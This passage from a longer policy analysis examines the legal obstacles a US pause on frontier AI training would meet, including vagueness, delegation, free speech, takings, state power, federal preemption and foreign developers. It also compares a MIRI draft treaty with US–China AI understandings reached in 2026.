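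## What legal limits would a national pause meet?

Companies facing a mandatory pause would almost certainly challenge it in court. The main constitutional objections don't rule out a pause, but they affect how Congress would need to write it. States have less room to act, and even a federal law would lose much of its effect if training moved abroad.

| Objection | Leading case | Settled law | Still in dispute |
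|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criminal law | *Johnson v. United States* (2015) | A criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids | Whether any definition of superintelligence does so |
| Delegation to an agency | *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) | Congress may leave details to an agency if it supplies a guiding principle | Whether the Supreme Court will start to demand more |
| Major questions | *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast importance | How clear the authority must be |
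| Free speech | *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), on disclosure | The First Amendment limits forced disclosure | Which test applies to AI safety reports, and whether training a model is speech |
| Compensation | *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) | A temporary moratorium does not automatically require payment | How long it may last, and how the rule applies to chips and models |

### Vagueness in a criminal law

In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened prison sentences for repeat offenders. The law counted any earlier felony that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical case of that felony and guess how dangerous it was, regardless of what the defendant had done. The Court held that this gave people no fair notice and invited arbitrary enforcement. It did not object to laws under which a jury judges the risk of a defendant's actual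 conduct.

A limit of 10²⁵ operations would easily pass this test. The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill is more open to challenge, because a judge would have to decide which "domains" count and who is a typical human before comparing the model with them. The sponsors' best reply is that the bill's prison terms require recklessness. The Court said in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that such a requirement can make up for some vagueness, and a research director whose own evaluators had warned her could hardly claim surprise. But the warning would have to be specific, because if they told her only that the model beat humans at "many" tasks, she still wouldn't know whether the law covered it.

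The new department could fix much of this by publishing its tests and passing scores before it enforced the ban. A ruling on California's AB 2013, which makes AI developers post a "high-level summary" of their training data, gives this approach some support. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal thought the phrase might not be "the picture of clarity" on its own, but the list of twelve topics after it probably made it clear enough. Courts require clearer wording in criminal laws than in rules about website disclosures, so a criminal law would need a more exact list.

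### Delegation and major questions

Congress can't give away its power to make law, but it can let an agency fill in details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down delegations to the executive branch on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. In *Consumers' Research* it upheld, six to three, a system that lets the Federal Communications Commission set the charge phone companies pay to support service for poor and rural customers. Criminal penalties alone don't change the result. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld a law letting the attorney general temporarily outlaw new drugs after finding an imminent hazard to public safety.

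The Sanders and Casar bill would have the secretary of the new department adjust the compute threshold every year, and each change could turn lawful training into a crime. Congress could defend this power more easily if it listed what the secretary must consider, such as efficiency gains and capability test results. Under Hawley's testing bill, according to the unofficial bill guide Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could replace the definition of a covered system only by a rule that Congress approved. Requiring approval removes most of the constitutional doubt, but it would leave an outdated threshold in force whenever Congress was slow to vote.

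Some justices and scholars want a stricter limit, under which agencies could find facts and fill in details but not settle policy. Courts applying that limit might still let an agency set a yearly compute figure. They would be more likely to strike down a power to decide whether the pause should end, which is another reason to write the exit condition into the statute.

The major questions doctrine is a separate rule about how judges read statutes. In *West Virginia*, the Environmental Protection Agency had used an old section of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's power supply away from coal. The Court held that a decision of such economic and political importance needs "clear congressional authorization". A statute that expressly orders a pause provides that authorization, so the doctrine is a much bigger obstacle for a president who tries to order one under existing law. In *Learning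 Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that a 1977 emergency powers act did not let the president impose tariffs. A president who used the same act to halt AI training inside the United States could expect a similar challenge.

Companies could also invoke the doctrine after Congress had acted. If the department used a general power over safety rules to prolong the pause for years, they could argue that Congress had authorized only a temporary one. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a court would decide for itself whether a disputed model met the definition of superintelligence.

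### Is training a model speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects the training of an AI model. Two appeals courts have ruled on ordinary computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is protected, but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

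A compute limit fits the reasoning in *Corley* because it would apply to every large training run, regardless of the model's subject or opinions. The government would probably have to show only that the limit served an important purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing a model's weights is harder to defend because publication is closer to ordinary speech, though scholars disagree about whether weights, which are billions of numbers that no human can read, express anything. A law that defined dangerous systems by what they write, for example by banning models that produce persuasive propaganda, would face a greater legal risk because a court might see it as a rule about content.

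### Compelled disclosure

Disclosure duties are in more immediate danger, because a case about them has already reached an appeals court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a judge might apply to a law that makes a company publish something:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
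- Under the test from *Central Hudson*, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The test from *Zauderer* is the easiest to pass. It allows commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

Courts applied *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses until *NIFLA v. Becerra*. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down notices that California had required from crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion is "anything but" uncontroversial. Lower courts have since treated scientific disagreement as controversy too, blocking cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because researchers dispute the risk.

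xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. On March 4, 2026, Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the easier test and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI on appeal could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief on California's side, expects the state to win. So, probably, do people who watched the hearing on November 18: Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions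 upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The company's opponents include the Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free speech organization that argues that users need this information to make informed decisions.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. Requiring a developer to report that a training run used 4 × 10²⁵ operations follows that advice, but requiring it to publish an assessment of whether a model could kill 50 people does not. The second requirement resembles a California law on children's online safety that the Ninth Circuit blocked because it made businesses "opine on" the risk of harmful content. Defenders of AI safety reports can answer that the developer gives its own view of its own product, and that the government does not tell it what to conclude.

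A pause could avoid some of this difficulty because a developer that submits a safety case to end it is applying for permission, much as a drug company does when it submits trial results. The regulator can also read the evidence without publishing it.

### Idle chips and half-built data centers

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts property severely enough. The closest precedent for a pause is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*. A public agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. Landowners wanted payment for the lost time, but the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. Judges must weigh the economic loss, the owner's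 reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The majority added that a moratorium lasting more than a year may deserve "special skepticism".

The data center moratorium in S. 4214 looks most like the one in *Tahoe-Sierra*. A company with a half-finished building would have the best takings claim. Because the moratorium has no end date, the government would have trouble describing it as temporary.

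Under a pause on training, owners could still use their chips to serve customers. If 16,000 chips would have earned $3 an hour each in training but earn only $2 serving customers, the owner loses about $69 million over 180 days (16,000 × 24 × 180 × $1), or a third of the expected income. Courts have denied compensation for proportionally far greater losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking cut the value of one owner's land from about $800,000 to $60,000, and the Supreme Court still ruled for the city.

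The government might have to pay if it seized chips or models from a company that had broken no law. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment when the government demanded part of farmers' raisin crops. Companies may also claim that forced disclosure destroys the value of their trade secrets. xAI made that argument against AB 2013, but the judge found it unlikely to succeed as xAI had presented it, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A company that won a takings claim would normally get money rather than permission to resume training.

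### Can a state impose a pause?

Congress can regulate AI training because it has power over interstate commerce, and the large developers sell nationwide. States can protect their residents' safety, but they can't unduly burden trade with other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from elsewhere, so the law changed how farmers in other states worked. The justices rejected the claim that this effect alone made the law invalid, since a company that sells in a state normally has to follow that state's rules about the product.

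California could therefore probably ban in-state sales of any model trained above some limit, wherever the training took place. It could also ban training within its borders. An order barring a Texas company from training in Texas would be much harder to defend, because it would directly control conduct outside California. The nonprofits that asked a San Francisco court to freeze development at five companies could face this problem. Most of the defendants are headquartered in California, but they can train models in data centers elsewhere.

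President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws through executive action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to displace state law. EPIC has the stronger argument, because overriding a state law takes a federal statute or a binding regulation, and a policy statement is neither.

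Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. It binds federal agencies but could not override a later act of Congress that required licenses, though Trump could veto such an act.

The lawsuits of 2026 have not yet produced a ruling on whether a state may regulate frontier safety. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, but the governor signed a weaker replacement on May 14 before any court ruled. AB 2013 concerns training data, so even a final ruling on it would settle only part of the question.

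### Federal preemption

Congress can override state AI laws, and the technology industry has asked it to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, two House members released a narrower draft bill, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trahan published a revised outline on November 19. The draft, the bill and the outline would each affect a state pause differently.

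| Version | Which state laws would give way | Would a state pause survive? |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Those "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | No |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | "New substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Probably, but not an audit requirement attached to it |
| Trahan's November outline | Those less protective than the federal act | Yes, if it counts as more protective |

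Even under the second version, a developer could argue that a state pause conflicted with the federal act's purpose. Under the third, someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. A state might, for example, require stronger audits than the federal act but allow more time to report incidents.

The industry's main argument is consistency. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that CCIA president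 Matt Schruers argued at a December panel that conflicting rules hurt smaller businesses most.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year bar on state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. On that view, a pause on frontier training should come from Congress, since a developer could escape a state pause by moving its training to another state.

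Obernolte hopes to get the bill through the House before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to the Russian newspaper report *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US try to lock in weak AI regulation") (Vedomosti, 2026). In that Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as counted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will be four votes short of the 60 they would usually need in the Senate to preempt state laws or impose a national pause.

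### Reaching developers abroad

A US pause would bind companies and people in the United States. It could also cover a US company's work in other countries, but courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, as the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A drafter should therefore expressly include foreign subsidiaries.

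Congress has three main ways to put pressure on a foreign developer. The first is to restrict access to the US market. The EU AI Act uses market access in this way, applying to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A sales ban matters to a company that wants American customers, but it has no effect on a foreign government that trains a model for its own use and little on a developer that gives its model weights away online.

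Export controls on chips can also reach those developers. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. That exemption makes sense for a rule aimed at China, but it would leave a gap in a national pause. An American developer could send its chips to Malaysia and continue its work there unless the pause also covered work abroad.

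Some restricted chips also get past controls, and controls don't affect chips that a rival already has. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. A scandal over the company's links to Nvidia's chief executive has led members of both parties to seek tighter controls in the annual defense bill. A separate bipartisan bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan, 2026), has been in a Senate committee since April.

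Finally, Congress could require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and refuse to host their large training runs. Export law developed to control goods and technical information that cross a border, but a chip rented from abroad stays where it is. Congress would do better to cover remote access explicitly than to rely on an agency to stretch an older statute.

A determined developer could still move abroad. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a small portable drive. The law can forbid an engineer to export the drive, but it can't easily stop her from taking a job in another country and using what she knows to rebuild the model. Large clusters of chips are much harder to hide or replace, so controls on hardware would probably remain effective longer than controls on models and methods.

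### Would a pause only help rivals?

The strength of the objection that China would use a pause to catch up depends on the size of the US lead and how fast Chinese developers can advance alone. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This is close to Amodei's estimate.

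If Chinese developers kept their current speed, a six-month pause would cut a seven-month American lead to one month and eliminate a four-month lead. But they owe some of that speed to copying American methods and training on the output of American models. If they advanced only half as fast without a leader to copy, the same pause would shorten the American lead by three months. Nobody knows how much they would actually slow down, and that uncertainty favors a short pause with a fixed limit over an open-ended one, at least for someone whose main concern is China.

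Supporters of a pause can also argue that only the leading country can slow down first without falling behind, and that its restraint might persuade others to follow. The argument is plausible only if China's leaders fear losing control of AI more than they want to overtake the United States.

A more cautious drafter could make the duty conditional, so that the pause would start once the president certified that China had adopted a comparable limit and would be suspended if China broke that limit. Precedent strongly supports this design. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld a law under which the president could end duty-free imports from countries that he found were treating American goods unfairly. But a president who opposed the pause could block it by never making the certification. Congress could give the decision to an independent commission instead, though the president would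 still control the negotiations.

### A draft treaty and a diplomatic dialogue

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops work toward superintelligence until it can proceed safely.

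The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any later round of training above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under monitoring. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and training Meta's Llama 3 405B took almost 40 times as many operations as the limit would allow.

Governments would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, and keep it where inspectors could monitor its use. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a secret cluster of 16 would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations but almost five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit is therefore low enough that nearly anyone who could break the training ban would have to register, though someone might avoid it by linking several small clusters.

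Inspectors could visit suspicious sites, and members would share intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Against a country that pursued superintelligence anyway, the coalition could begin with economic pressure and escalate to sabotaging or destroying the hardware. The provision for such attacks is the most alarming part of the draft, since attacking a nuclear power's data centers could start a war. Defenders of the draft can answer that a limit nobody will enforce doesn't prevent superintelligence, and that a credible threat might never have to be carried out.

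More efficient training methods would weaken the compute limit over time, so the draft would also restrict research into them. In the United States, that restriction would raise much greater First Amendment problems than the compute limit, because publishing a scientific idea is speech under any of the tests.

The United States and China have agreed to far less. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, in which the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it "AI". The difference is only one of vocabulary, but a treaty that banned "superintelligence" in one language and "AI" in the other would be unworkable.

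Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on November 19, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese account, Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

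| | MIRI draft | US–China understandings, September–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10²⁴ operations | None |
| Chips | Registered and monitored | No joint rule; the United States restricts exports |
| Verification | Inspections and shared intelligence | None announced |
| Incidents | Part of a wider monitoring system | Direct channel between governments |
| Response to a breach | From economic pressure to destroying hardware | None announced |

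The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could honor it while training models of any size. An incident channel is more relevant to a pause, because a government that learns early that a rival has lost control of an AI system may have time to respond. The two countries could also use the channel to raise suspected breaches if they ever agreed on a limit.

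Trump doesn't want such a limit. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported in September.

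### What a treaty would need from national law

A president can sign a treaty, but two thirds of the senators voting must approve it. Congress can instead approve an international agreement by ordinary legislation, which takes a majority in each chamber unless opponents filibuster it in the Senate.

Approving a treaty would not usually be enough to bind a company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that many treaties create obligations between countries without becoming law that American courts can enforce. Congress would have to pass a statute to make exceeding the training limit an offense, require owners to register their chips, and assign an agency to enforce both rules. That statute would face the same objections about vagueness and free speech as a purely national pause.

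The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, so inspections need particular care. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors enter private plants, is a useful model. Under a 1998 act of Congress, officials seek a warrant if an American owner refuses to let the inspectors in. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure and rules to stop foreign inspectors from copying weights or trade secrets. China would have to write equivalent duties into its own law and give foreign inspectors access that it has rarely allowed.

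The statute should also specify whether the pause continues if the treaty ends. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and the courts have not stopped them, but a president can't repeal an act of Congress. If the statute applied only while the treaty was in force, a president could end the pause by withdrawing. If it applied regardless of the treaty, American companies would remain bound after a withdrawal, even if their Chinese competitors were free to resume.
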